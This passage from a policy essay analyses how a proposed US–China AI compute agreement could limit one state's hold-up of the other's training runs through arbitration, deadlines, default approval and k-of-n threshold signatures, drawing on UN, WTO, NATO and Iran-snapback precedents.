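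An arbitrator could go further and decide whether B had met the conditions for using the general security ground, but this takes time. Ukraine complained in September 2016 and got its ruling in April 2019. A refused applicant could not wait that long, so arbitration would need the deadlines discussed in the next section. The arbitrator may also lack evidence. Article XXI allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security, and Russia relied on this when it declined to explain itself further. B might likewise say that its objection rests on secret intelligence. The agreement could let the arbitrator see such evidence in private and require the arbitrator to disregard any evidence that B refuses to show.

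B should bear the burden of proof, because every week of argument hurts A and may not hurt B. It would be reasonable for the panel to decide the facts and for an arbitrator to decide whether B had met the conditions for using the general ground. B would still judge how much risk is too much, but only once it had met those conditions.

B can't prove an objection without information about the run. Scher and colleagues would have A show all its training code and data, with an estimate of the compute, under supervision. Under their draft, the technical body can also ask for "any additional documentation", and information about declared runs goes to both governments. B's officials could use this access to learn A's newest methods, or stall by asking for more. The agreement should therefore list what an application must contain and treat the application as complete once A has supplied everything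 on the list.

Cryptography might reduce how much A has to reveal. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without disclosing anything else. The usual illustration is a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He shows them to a friend, puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right twenty times running would be about one in a million. If she gets all twenty right, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

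For a training run, A could give B a digital fingerprint of its code and prove, without revealing the code, that running it would use no more than the declared compute. Before training started, the chips would check that the code they were about to run matched the fingerprint. Such proofs work only for claims precise enough for a computer to check, such as "this run uses less than 10²³ FLOP". They could not show that a model is safe, so they suit a closed list of grounds for refusal much better than a general security ground.

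Proofs about training and on-chip metering are some way off. Ansari rates them among the least mature of twenty hardware mechanisms. Today's rules rely on developers' reported compute figures, and no government that Ansari surveys can check them independently. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify the counts. For now, settling a dispute over compute would depend on inspectors at the site.

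### When safety is the pretext

If the agreement bans refusals linked to other disputes, B has a reason to present such a refusal as a safety objection. A closed list of grounds makes this pretext problem manageable, because A can fix the defect B cites whatever B's motive. Under the general ground, an arbitrator would have to judge whether the stated danger was B's real reason, and several signs could help.

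Timing is the most obvious sign that a refusal is linked to another dispute. China vetoed the UN force in Macedonia 29 days after the country recognised Taiwan. But timing is weaker evidence between rivals who are always quarrelling. Suppose that half of B's refusals on the general ground are linked to other disputes, and that four in five of those come within a month of a quarrel. If one in five honest refusals also comes within a month of a quarrel, by coincidence, then a refusal with that timing has an 80 per cent chance of being linked. If quarrels are so frequent that three in five honest refusals come that soon after one, the chance is 57 per cent.

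If A fixes the problem that B named and B then raises another that it could have seen at the start, the first problem probably wasn't why B withheld its signature. An agreement can make this easier to spot by requiring B to state all its objections at once and allowing later ones only if B has new information.

B's earlier decisions are the best comparison for a refusal. If B approved a run of similar size and method in the spring, it should be able to say what it has learned since. The refusal can also be compared with runs in B's own laboratories and those of its allies, because a danger that B tolerates at home is probably not its reason for refusing.

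Sometimes the clearest sign of a pretext appears only when the refusal ends. China approved the Guatemalan mission ten days after vetoing it, and the Soviet Union accepted twelve states a day after vetoing them. If B signs an unchanged application just after A cancels an arms sale, B's safety objection was almost certainly a pretext. By then A has already made the concession, but the evidence will help the arbitrator judge B's next refusal if the agreement requires a record of every application, objection and approval.

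B could hide these signs by objecting to a few harmless runs each year, so that a refusal during a crisis would look routine, or by varying its standards enough to make its earlier decisions hard to compare. Few arbitrators would want to rule that a great power had lied. The WTO panel had evidence about the timing of Russia's restrictions and still found nothing to suggest that Russia was using the exception simply to evade its obligations. A drafter could instead ask the arbitrator to decide only whether two or more of these signs are present. If they are, B would lose the use of the general ground for that run and would have to name a defect from the closed list or sign.

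## Setting deadlines and deciding what silence means

A gains little from an arbitrator's rejection of B's objection if the decision takes two years and A's chips sit idle in the meantime. In the bargaining formula, the concession B can demand rises linearly with the length of its refusal. Each month adds 4 in the base case, so a rule that ends refusals sooner directly reduces B's leverage.

Agreements often set expiry dates, and the effect depends on what expires. An expiry date on B's refusal shortens a hold-up, because A may start the run when the date passes unless B acts again. If A's permission expires instead, A's chips stop on that date unless B acts again, so B gets a new chance to hold up A at every renewal.

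### Permissions that run out

In Aarne and Petrie's design, chips lock down unless the approvers replace the rules every three months or so, which keeps everyone on the latest version. If owners instead had to report which version their chips were running and faced threats if they fell behind, an owner could install the new version, report it, and then go back to the old one. Even if the chips prevented that, a state could wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules and then own the only chips that could still break those rules. With an expiry date, both tricks work only until the old version expires.

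Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that corrections spread quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the software settles, then shorten again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. A would then need B's signature more often, just when a month of delay would do it the most harm. Even with three-month lifetimes, an expiry has a one-in-three chance of falling in any given month of crisis, compared with one in twelve for a yearly allowance.

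B's own devices would lock down too, which limits the concession it can demand. Suppose A would lose 15 a month in a lock-down and B, which has fewer chips, would lose 12. A six-month refusal would earn B a concession of (15 − 12) × 6 / 2 = 9. If B has secretly found a way to keep its chips running, its loss falls to zero and the concession rises to 45.

The lock-down could last longer than six months, because an expired version stays expired. If nobody signs a new one, the lock-down continues until A concedes, leaves the agreement or defeats the locks on its own chips. The parties could reduce this danger by starting to negotiate each new version two months before the old one expires, so that any dispute begins while the chips are still running. But if each version lasts three months, they would spend two months out of every three negotiating.

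The baseline ruleset would make expiry less damaging. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research, the agreement might not need a separate way to extend old rules. In the worked example, A's monthly loss would fall from 15 to about 10, since A could still run its existing models. Aarne and Petrie add that a major state would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, so B would keep a good deal of leverage.

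Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would install a new version only if they liked it, and no version would need to expire. But the approvers could never add a restriction when they discovered a new danger, or force anyone to install a correction. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet after a serious accident, when governments might ban all large computations and then add exceptions one at a time. A ratchet would remove the renewals, but B could still hold up each exception A asked for.

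### How Russia narrowed the Syrian aid mandate

The UN had an expiring permission of this kind to deliver aid to rebel-held parts of Syria. In July 2014, Security Council Resolution 2165 allowed UN agencies to bring aid through four border crossings for 180 days without the Syrian government's consent. The Council renewed it five times, for a year each time, and kept all four crossings. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally on the Council, voted for some of these renewals and abstained on others.

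In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed the next renewal. On 10 January 2020, the last day of the mandate, the Council kept two of the four crossings for only six months. In July 2020, after more vetoes, the mandate lapsed for a day before the Council renewed it with a single crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal, and the other members accepted six months.

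In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, and this time the Council found no compromise. Two days later the Syrian government offered its consent for the UN to use the Bab al-Hawa crossing. Russia had argued for years that aid should go through Damascus.

Russia's demands were about Syria, so these were not linked refusals, and it said that deliveries without consent infringed Syrian sovereignty. But the sequence shows how an expiring permission favours whoever is content to let it lapse. The states that wanted deliveries to continue faced repeated deadlines, after which the trucks would have no authority to cross, and until 2023 they settled for what Russia would accept.

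Russia's gains included a shorter term, which brought the next renewal sooner. The text of an AI agreement should fix the length of each licence, so that B can't ask for a shorter one in exchange for its signature.

### Refusals that run out

Under default approval, a request counts as approved if no valid objection arrives before a deadline. B can then no longer block A by staying silent, but it can still object on the last day. A stronger rule also makes objections expire, say two months after A applied. In the base case, this reduces the concession from 24 to (10 − 2) × 2 / 2 = 8. In the steep case, where A's monthly loss doubles every four months, the concession falls from about 47 to about 10.

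NATO's silence procedure sets a deadline for objecting to a proposal but not for resolving an objection. NATO's members decide by consensus, and officials often circulate a draft that takes effect unless a member objects in writing by a set time. In February 2003, with an invasion of Iraq approaching, NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, used the procedure for plans to help defend Turkey. France, Belgium and Germany objected because they thought the planning would treat war as inevitable. The allies reached agreement six days later, in a committee on which France did not sit.

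A silence procedure prevents a member from blocking a decision by not responding, and it leaves a dated record of who objected. It can't stop a member that is willing to object openly.

Scher and colleagues' draft presumes approval for safe activities and for sales of AI chips between members. A drafter could easily mistake this for default approval, but without a deadline, A can expect a yes and still not be free to proceed when no answer comes. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but the chips can't move until the technical body approves, even after the 14 days have passed.

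Default approval is easy to write into a treaty that relies on inspectors, because A can start the run the day after the deadline. It is harder to build into chips that wait for B's signature, because they won't run without it even if B stays silent. If the chips were instead designed to start unless they received an objection, A could keep B's objection from reaching them. Someone other than A would therefore need a signing key to certify that the deadline had passed without a valid objection.

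### The American argument about missed deadlines

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a form of default approval for AI models in the United States. Under a new federal law, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The law would set a time limit for the evaluation, though OpenAI does not suggest a length. If CAISI missed the deadline, whether because it lacked staff or hardware or for another reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

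This is a company's proposal, not law, and it covers release rather than training. CAISI could not block a model even if it finished on time. It would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. The government's own arrangement is even looser. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence, so nobody has to decide what the government's silence means.

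The best criticism of OpenAI's deadline is in Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, because a model could then ship without the regulator having had time to look at it. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan thinks hiring experts would be a harder problem than funding, because the companies can pay them more. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also grants that OpenAI's design legitimately aims to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its product.

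Anthropic published a competing proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, eight days after OpenAI's. It argues that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power. A deadline matters more under a scheme like this, because a regulator that can block a model can also block it by failing to decide.

Khan's objection is weaker when applied to a rival state. The United States and China can each afford enough inspectors to review a few dozen runs a year, so if B misses a deadline, it has probably chosen to. But A controls how much work B's inspectors have. Suppose they can review five runs a month, the deadline is two months, and A submits twenty runs on the same day. By the deadline they have reviewed ten, and the other ten start without a review. The agreement should limit how many applications A can have pending at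 once, based on the number of inspectors B has promised to supply.

### The Iran snapback

A default can also restore restrictions. The Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in Resolution 2231, which lifted the UN's earlier sanctions. The Western governments knew that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted rather than on reimposing them. Any party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. If the Council did not then pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions came back. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution.

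The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disputed its right to do so, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a stronger claim because they had stayed in the agreement. They made their complaint on 28 August 2025, after offering to delay it if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes out of fifteen, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month postponement also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

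Iran, Russia and China denied that they had, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's procedure for disputes. On 18 October, the date Resolution 2231 was due to end, the three governments declared that it had expired along with all its restrictions. The Europeans and the United States hold that the old resolutions bind every UN member. The automatic rule formally settled the matter, but sanctions work only if governments enforce them, and two permanent members, Russia and China, refused to.

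A similar rule in an AI agreement would let A start its runs freely until B complained, then halt them unless both states voted to let them continue. B would not need to justify its complaint to anyone who could overrule it. This design works well if the main danger is that A will cheat and B will be unable to respond, but very badly if the main danger is hold-up, because B could threaten to complain whenever it wanted something. The Europeans used their threat to seek concessions, but only on Iran's nuclear programme.

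Scher and colleagues set the opposite default for urgent dangers. If the director-general of their technical body sees such a danger, he or she can immediately lower the permitted size of training runs. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. This protects A from a lasting restriction that it has not accepted. But if A's laboratories have discovered a dangerous new method and are profiting from it, A can also block approval and let the lower limit lapse.

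The Iranian case also shows how an expiry date encourages people to use a right. The European governments would have lost the snapback on 18 October 2025, and because the procedure took 30 days, they had to start it by mid-September. If B loses its right to object on the sixtieth day, it may object on the fifty-ninth to keep its options open. A deadline could therefore produce more formal refusals than having no deadline, including some from inspectors who only wanted two more weeks.

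### What an expiring refusal costs in safety

A time limit ends sincere refusals as well as those linked to other disputes, so shortening it can make an unsafe run more likely. Suppose that an unsafe run would mean a loss of 400 for A, as much as forty months of delay. Cutting the limit from six months to two saves A 16 when B is using its veto as leverage. This is worthwhile for A only if it raises the chance of an unsafe run by less than 16 / 400, or four percentage points. Each extra month of review means a loss of 4 for A, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least one percentage point.

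The chance that the shorter limit does harm is smaller than the chance that a run is unsafe. In the base case the run goes ahead after six months anyway, so the shorter limit does harm only if someone would have found and dealt with the danger in the four months it removes.

A also doesn't know which kind of refusal it will face. If half of B's refusals are linked, A saves 16 half the time and risks 400 the other half, so the break-even chance is still 4 per cent. If only one in five is linked, it falls to 1 per cent. But some sincere objections are mistaken, and when one of those expires, A starts a safe run four months sooner, which is worth 40. Counting that gain raises the break-even chance to about 13 per cent when half of the refusals are linked.

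These sums count only A's losses. An unsafe run might also harm B and countries outside the agreement, whereas the 16 is only a transfer from A to B. A drafter acting for everyone should count the whole harm, and should count the 16 only to the extent that fear of losing it would keep A out of the agreement or drive it to leave. A plain two-month limit is therefore hard to defend for a run larger than any before it, but much easier for a run of familiar size and method, where four more months of review would probably find nothing.

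### Keeping a sincere objection alive

There are several ways to let a sincere objection continue past the time limit, and each gives B back some leverage. The table starts from a two-month limit and uses the base-case figures.

| Rule | Longest linked refusal | Concession | What happens to a sincere objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 2 months | 8 | It ends after two months |
| One two-month extension | 4 months | 16 | It ends after four months |
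| Six months for an objection backed by evidence | 2 months, or 6 if B's evidence passes | 8, or 24 | It ends after six months |
| A longer pause only if a panel confirms it | 2 months, or more if the panel errs | 8, or slightly more | It lasts as long as the panel confirms it |

A single extension is the simplest option, and it is close to what Khan suggests for CAISI. A can plan for it by applying four months ahead. But B has no reason not to take the extension every time, so in practice the limit becomes four months. The agreement must also specify what happens when A changes its plan in response to an objection. If each revised plan counts as a new application with a new limit, B can keep asking for small changes so that the limit never runs out. Changes that B requested should therefore leave the original deadline in place.

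Giving more time to objections backed by evidence encourages B to explain its reasons, which also makes a pretext easier to spot. But unless someone other than B decides whether the evidence is good enough, B can get six months with weak evidence as easily as with strong evidence.

With a panel, B could stop any run for two months on its own authority, and the pause would continue only if the panel found that the danger was real enough to need more time. If the panel wrongly confirmed one linked refusal in five, for four more months each time, the average linked refusal would last 2.8 months and the concession would be about 11. That is 3 more than under a strict limit, but a sincere objection could last until A had dealt with the danger. Among these rules, the panel gives the best protection against an unsafe run for the leverage it leaves with B, provided that it can do its work.

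The panel needs its own deadline, and the agreement has to say what happens to the pause if the panel misses it. If the pause continues, B gains by keeping the panel from meeting, and if it ends, A gains by doing the same. One answer is to decide by default against whichever state has left its seat empty or withheld what the panel asked for. If both have cooperated and the panel still can't decide, the pause might continue for novel training runs and end for familiar ones.

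The same questions arise when a run is already under way. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until that body considers the run safe, with no time limit. Since the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, A might veto the order to pause, and B might veto the decision to resume. Anyone copying this provision should state which of those decisions a member can veto. Halting mid-run also leaves A's chips idle, with no other work planned for them, so the panel should review the halt within days.

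### Questions that stop the clock

B can get around any of these limits if it controls when the clock runs. It could say that A's application is incomplete, or ask a question and stop the clock until it has the answer. Since each month of delay is worth 4 to B, three rounds of questions that take a month each would raise what it could extract under a two-month limit from 8 to 20, close to the original 24.

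American merger law sets a deadline of this kind. Large companies must notify the government before they merge, and may go ahead after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. Such a request suspends the deadline until the companies have substantially complied, which often takes months. Officials then have another 30 days, after which they must go to court if they want to stop the merger. Companies accept this partly because officials can make only one such request.

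An AI agreement could borrow that limit. B would have ten days after A applied to say which items on the agreed list of contents were missing from the application, and after that the application would count as complete. B could then send one set of questions within the first month. The clock would stop while A prepared its answers, but not while B read them, so A could end the delay by answering quickly. B could ask further questions only about something new in A's answers. If A and B disagreed about whether an answer was adequate, the clock would keep running while the panel decided.

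These limits would sometimes cut off a legitimate line of inquiry. If an inspector noticed something odd in the sixth week that A's answers had not revealed, the inspector would have to take it to the panel instead of asking A directly. The panel could allow the question, and its decision would show whether B had found a real problem or was stalling.

If approval requires B's inspectors to be at the site, B can also delay a run by not sending them. If B's inspector falls ill, or B recalls its staff during a quarrel over Taiwan, nobody is there to sign. The agreement should treat an inspector's absence as silence, so that the run still starts on the due date. A could abuse that rule by refusing visas to B's inspectors, so the countdown to the due date should pause for as long as A keeps them out.

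## Letting other key-holders overrule one refusal

A deadline limits how long B's refusal lasts, but until it passes, B alone decides whether A waits. An agreement could instead give signing keys to other states and accept their signatures in place of B's.

### How k-of-n approval works

Under k-of-n approval, any k of n key-holders can approve a request. Suppose that A, B and a third state, C, each hold a key and that a training run needs two signatures. A signs its own request, so it needs only one more. If B refuses to sign unless the arms sale is cancelled, A can ask C to sign instead, so B can't block the run alone. But the same rule lets B and C block the run if they both refuse.

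In the strictest version, k equals n, as in the shared "start switch" that Sastry and colleagues imagined, so every extra key-holder is one more state that can block a run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls such an arrangement "akin to distributing a veto". Sastry and colleagues warn that well-meant efforts to give many people a veto have sometimes blocked the progress they were supposed to help. The Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft decides by consensus, so it would have this problem if it grew. The council may invite other states to its debates, but they get no vote.

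The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on what the key-holders are voting on. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver must agree to a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. If every approver must agree to a training run, the most cautious state decides, or the one that wants the most in return. Lowering k moves both decisions towards the middle of the group.

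### Splitting one key among several states

The simplest way to build this into a chip is to store a public number for each key-holder and have the guarantee processor count valid signatures. A threshold signature needs only one public number, because engineers split a single secret key into shares so that any k of them, but no fewer, can produce a signature.

A two-of-three rule can hide the secret key as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the line starts at 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right, it is at 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. A gets the first of these points, B the second and C the third. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One of them alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and they replace the line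 with a curve when more than two key-holders are needed.

If two states pooled their key shares, each would learn the whole key and could sign alone from then on. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method that avoids this. In the first round, each signer picks secret random numbers and publishes values that commit it to them. In the second, each signer combines its random numbers, its share and the message into a partial signature. A coordinator adds up the partial signatures, and the result passes the same check as a signature made by one person.

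Someone has to create the shares, however. Connolly and colleagues leave this step outside their protocol and describe only a version with a trusted dealer, who would know the whole key. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a dealer that the other controlled, so they would need a more complicated method in which the key-holders generate the shares together and nobody sees the whole key.

An ordinary threshold signature also conceals who signed. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) distinguishes this private kind from an accountable kind that identifies every signer. It proposes a hybrid that looks private to the public but lets the holder of a secret tracing key find out who signed. Hiding the signers would protect C from B's anger, but it doesn't work with three key-holders. B knows that it did not sign, so A and C must have. With five key-holders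 and three signatures needed, B would know only that two of the three holders other than A and B had signed.

The cryptography is more developed than the hardware. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, invited submissions of threshold schemes in January to collect reference material, and was still holding preview talks in October. Nobody has built an AI chip that waits for several states' signatures. Ansari considers the idea speculative and leaves open who would choose the signatories and what should happen if one does not respond. A k-of-n rule partly answers the second question, since one key-holder's silence does not block approval as long as enough others reply.

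### What an override does to the concession

Suppose C immediately overrules three out of four of B's linked refusals. The fourth lasts the full six months, so the average refusal lasts 1.5 months. B's expected concession under the bargaining formula is then (10 − 2) × 1.5 / 2 = 6, down from 24. If C takes a month to decide, the average rises to 2.25 months and the concession to 9.

The three-in-four chance that C overrules B is an assumption, and the true figure probably depends on the dispute. C might readily overrule B when B is holding out for a fee, but hesitate in a crisis over Taiwan because B would remember that C had helped its rival. If C overrules B only one time in four, the concession is 18 even without any delay.

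C can also demand concessions for its signature. Once B has refused, only C can release A's run, and A would rather give C any amount below 24 than give B 24. B has a similar reason to offer C something to stay out. If C is the only outside key-holder, the override may therefore shift the hold-up from B to C. The override works better when several states could each supply the missing signature, because A can turn to another if the first asks too much.

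### Extending old rules when talks fail

Aarne and Petrie also consider how many approvers should have to sign an extension when the rules on the chips are about to expire and the approvers can't agree on new ones.

If one signature is enough, no state can cause a lock-down by refusing to sign. But an approver could cheat. For example, after all the approvers learn of a new danger and sign stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules exist.

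If a majority must sign, a party that wants to cheat needs others to sign with it. But Aarne and Petrie note that with three approvers, two can refuse to extend the rules until the third meets their demands, which might be for more safety or for a change of policy on Taiwan.

If all approvers must sign, any one of them can threaten a lock-down, which is the hold-up the extension was supposed to prevent. If the agreement is between the United States and China alone, the only options are to require one signature or both, because a majority of two parties is both of them.

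Aarne and Petrie suggest two defences against secret extensions. Chips could report remotely which rules they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and then run them in a hidden data centre. Or each approver's key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details of this second defence to further research. An accountable threshold signature would identify the cheat, but only once an inspector had found one of the chips.

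Under a looser rule for operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. If A is one of those states, it can license its own chips, so B has no leverage over them. The group can still shut down smuggled or missing chips if every member refuses to license them, but nobody can use the licences to restrain A.

### Why great powers want a blocking share

States could also have different numbers of votes. If a decision needs k votes out of n, a state can block it alone by holding n − k + 1 of them. With ten votes and seven needed, that is four. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, but a state with three votes would leave the others with the seven they need.)

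They expect every major state to insist on a share that large. Otherwise the others could pass rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, whether out of hostility or to make a leading developer share its technology. Nobody knows how to write a technical rule that would prevent this. Splitting a state's votes among independent representatives probably wouldn't help either, because its government would have an incentive to make them vote together.

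Aarne and Petrie see two reasons governments might worry less about being outvoted. An outvoted state could fall back on the baseline ruleset, though that would keep it out of frontier research. And a government that does not know whether it will lead or be trying to restrain the leader might want the group to have power over any single member. But the United States and China can guess fairly well which of them would be outvoted, on what, and by whom.

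This argument supports a state's defence against rules that bind its own chips, but gives much less support to a right to block someone else's training run. A drafter could therefore let B block new restrictions on B while allowing others to overrule B's refusal of A's run. B would answer that a dangerous model trained by A threatens it at least as much as an unfair rule does, which is reasonable if the model is new and powerful.

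### Earlier attempts to get round a veto

The great powers had this argument over nuclear weapons in 1946. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. States that cheated would be punished, and Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

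The Soviet Union refused. Its allies were a small minority in the UN, and Andrei Gromyko, its delegate, said in 1947 that the majority running the authority might make one-sided decisions and that his country could not count on its goodwill. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission had endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. There were obstacles besides the veto. Moscow would have had to open itself to inspection while only the Americans had the bomb, and it was already working on its own. Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, thought the clause was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules.

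In the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, great powers accepted a voting rule that prevents any single government from stopping an inspection. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours, three quarters of all its members, or 31, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that made the request nor the state to be inspected may vote.

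In an AI agreement, this rule could let A's run go ahead unless three quarters of the key-holders other than A and B voted to stop it. That would make the risky outcome the default, whereas the chemical rule makes the cautious outcome the default, because the inspection happens unless three quarters object. A closer equivalent would keep the run paused unless three quarters voted to let it proceed, which would leave B with much more leverage.

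There is also no record of how the chemical rule works under pressure. No member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although several accused others of breaking the rules. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

International inspection can work without a veto, though. Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council emulates the board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but no member of that board can block its decisions. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against.

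The UN has also moved blocked questions to a body with no vetoes. In the summer of 1950 the Security Council authorised military help for South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August and began to obstruct the Council. In November the General Assembly adopted a resolution called "Uniting for Peace", which lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace when a veto has stopped the Council from acting. No member can veto the Council's decision to call an emergency session of the Assembly, because the Council treats that vote as procedural.

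In 1956 Britain and France vetoed calls for an end to the attack on Egypt. The UN General Assembly then demanded a ceasefire and set up a UN force, and the fighting stopped within a week, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the vote. In the same month the Assembly told the Soviet Union to leave Hungary, but the Soviet army stayed. In March 2022, after a Russian veto, 141 states in the Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia did not withdraw.

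The Assembly could only recommend, and somebody still had to make a great power stop what it was doing. A key-holder that overrules B has an easier job, because A only needs permission and its chips start as soon as C signs. B could respond only outside the procedure, by imposing sanctions, sabotaging the run or leaving the agreement. The stability condition taken from Aarne and Petrie's model applies to B as well as A, and staying in the agreement becomes worth less to B each time the others overrule it on something it cares about.

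### Who could hold the other keys

Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan matter most to the supply of AI chips, but all four are American allies or depend on American protection. Beijing would see an agreement that gave them keys as favoring the United States, much as Moscow saw the authority Baruch proposed. Washington would likewise object to Russia holding a key, because Russia is aligned with China.

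Adding an ally of each side as a key-holder does not help. Suppose A, B, an ally of each and one neutral state hold five keys, and three signatures are needed. If the allies vote with their patrons, the neutral state decides every contested case, as C did when there were three keys.

Rivals have tried to agree on neutrals before. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a commission of four "neutral nations" to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs disagreed about inspections in the North, and in 1956 the command expelled the inspectors from the South. A country can also stop being accepted as neutral while an agreement is in force. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia then refused to accept it as a mediator.

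The remaining candidates are states such as India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which have reasons to stay on good terms with both powers. But both powers can buy their support or threaten them. The best evidence of this comes from the Security Council's ten elected members, most of them fairly poor countries that gain an important vote for two years.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) compared the aid countries received during their terms on the Council with what they received before and after. American aid rose by 59 per cent on average, and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. A typical developing country got about $16 million a year more from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the Council was dealing with major events. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland's *Global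 Horse Trading* (2009) found that elected members were also more likely to receive loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States is the largest shareholder, and found some evidence of softer conditions.

These studies show that votes attract money, but not how many votes the money changed, since the Council passes most resolutions by large majorities and donors may also pay for goodwill. Researchers have studied China's money less in this setting, but Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues found in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018) that African governments that voted with Beijing in the General Assembly tended to get more Chinese aid.

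Threats are easier to see. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against using force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid. Such pressure does not always work. Early in 2003 the United States lobbied six undecided Council members, including Guinea, Cameroon and Angola, for a resolution backing the invasion of Iraq, but it could not find the nine votes it needed and dropped the draft. In December 2017 Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to states that voted against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The UN General Assembly still condemned the recognition by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions.

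A signature on a frontier training run would be worth far more than $45 million to A and probably to B. The number of signatures required determines how much damage a bribe or threat can do. Suppose there are five key-holders, A signs its own request and B refuses. Each of the other three would sign despite a refusal linked to another dispute 70 per cent of the time, and would mistakenly sign for a dangerous run 10 per cent of the time. They decide independently and at the same time.

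| Signatures needed | Chance of overruling a linked refusal | Concession B can expect | Chance of approving a dangerous run over B's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 97% | About 1 | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 78% | About 5 | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | About 16 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 24 | 0% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, since it removes most of B's leverage and rarely lets a dangerous run through. Its weak point is the assumption that the three decide independently, because B would press all of them in the same week. If each became only 40 per cent likely to overrule B, the chance of an override would drop to 35 per cent, and the concession would return to about 16. A could press them too, and if its money made them careless about danger, the figures in the last column would get worse.

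Several choices would make the outside key-holders harder to influence. The agreement could draw the three by lot for each request from a longer list that A and B had both accepted, so that neither would know in advance whom to pay. Private signatures would stop a buyer from checking whether a key-holder had signed as agreed, though both sides would then have to trust whoever held the tracing key. Narrowing the question would probably help most. If a technical panel has already found that B's objection names no listed defect, the outside states only have to confirm that finding, and a state that refuses can't present its refusal as a judgement about safety.

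The United States and China may accept being outvoted only on narrow questions. Each might let others overrule it on whether A ran a required test, or on a run of familiar size and method, but keep the power to block any run larger than those before it. B would then keep its leverage over the two or three runs a year that matter most to A, and C could not overrule B on them.

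## Making refusal costly and delay bearable

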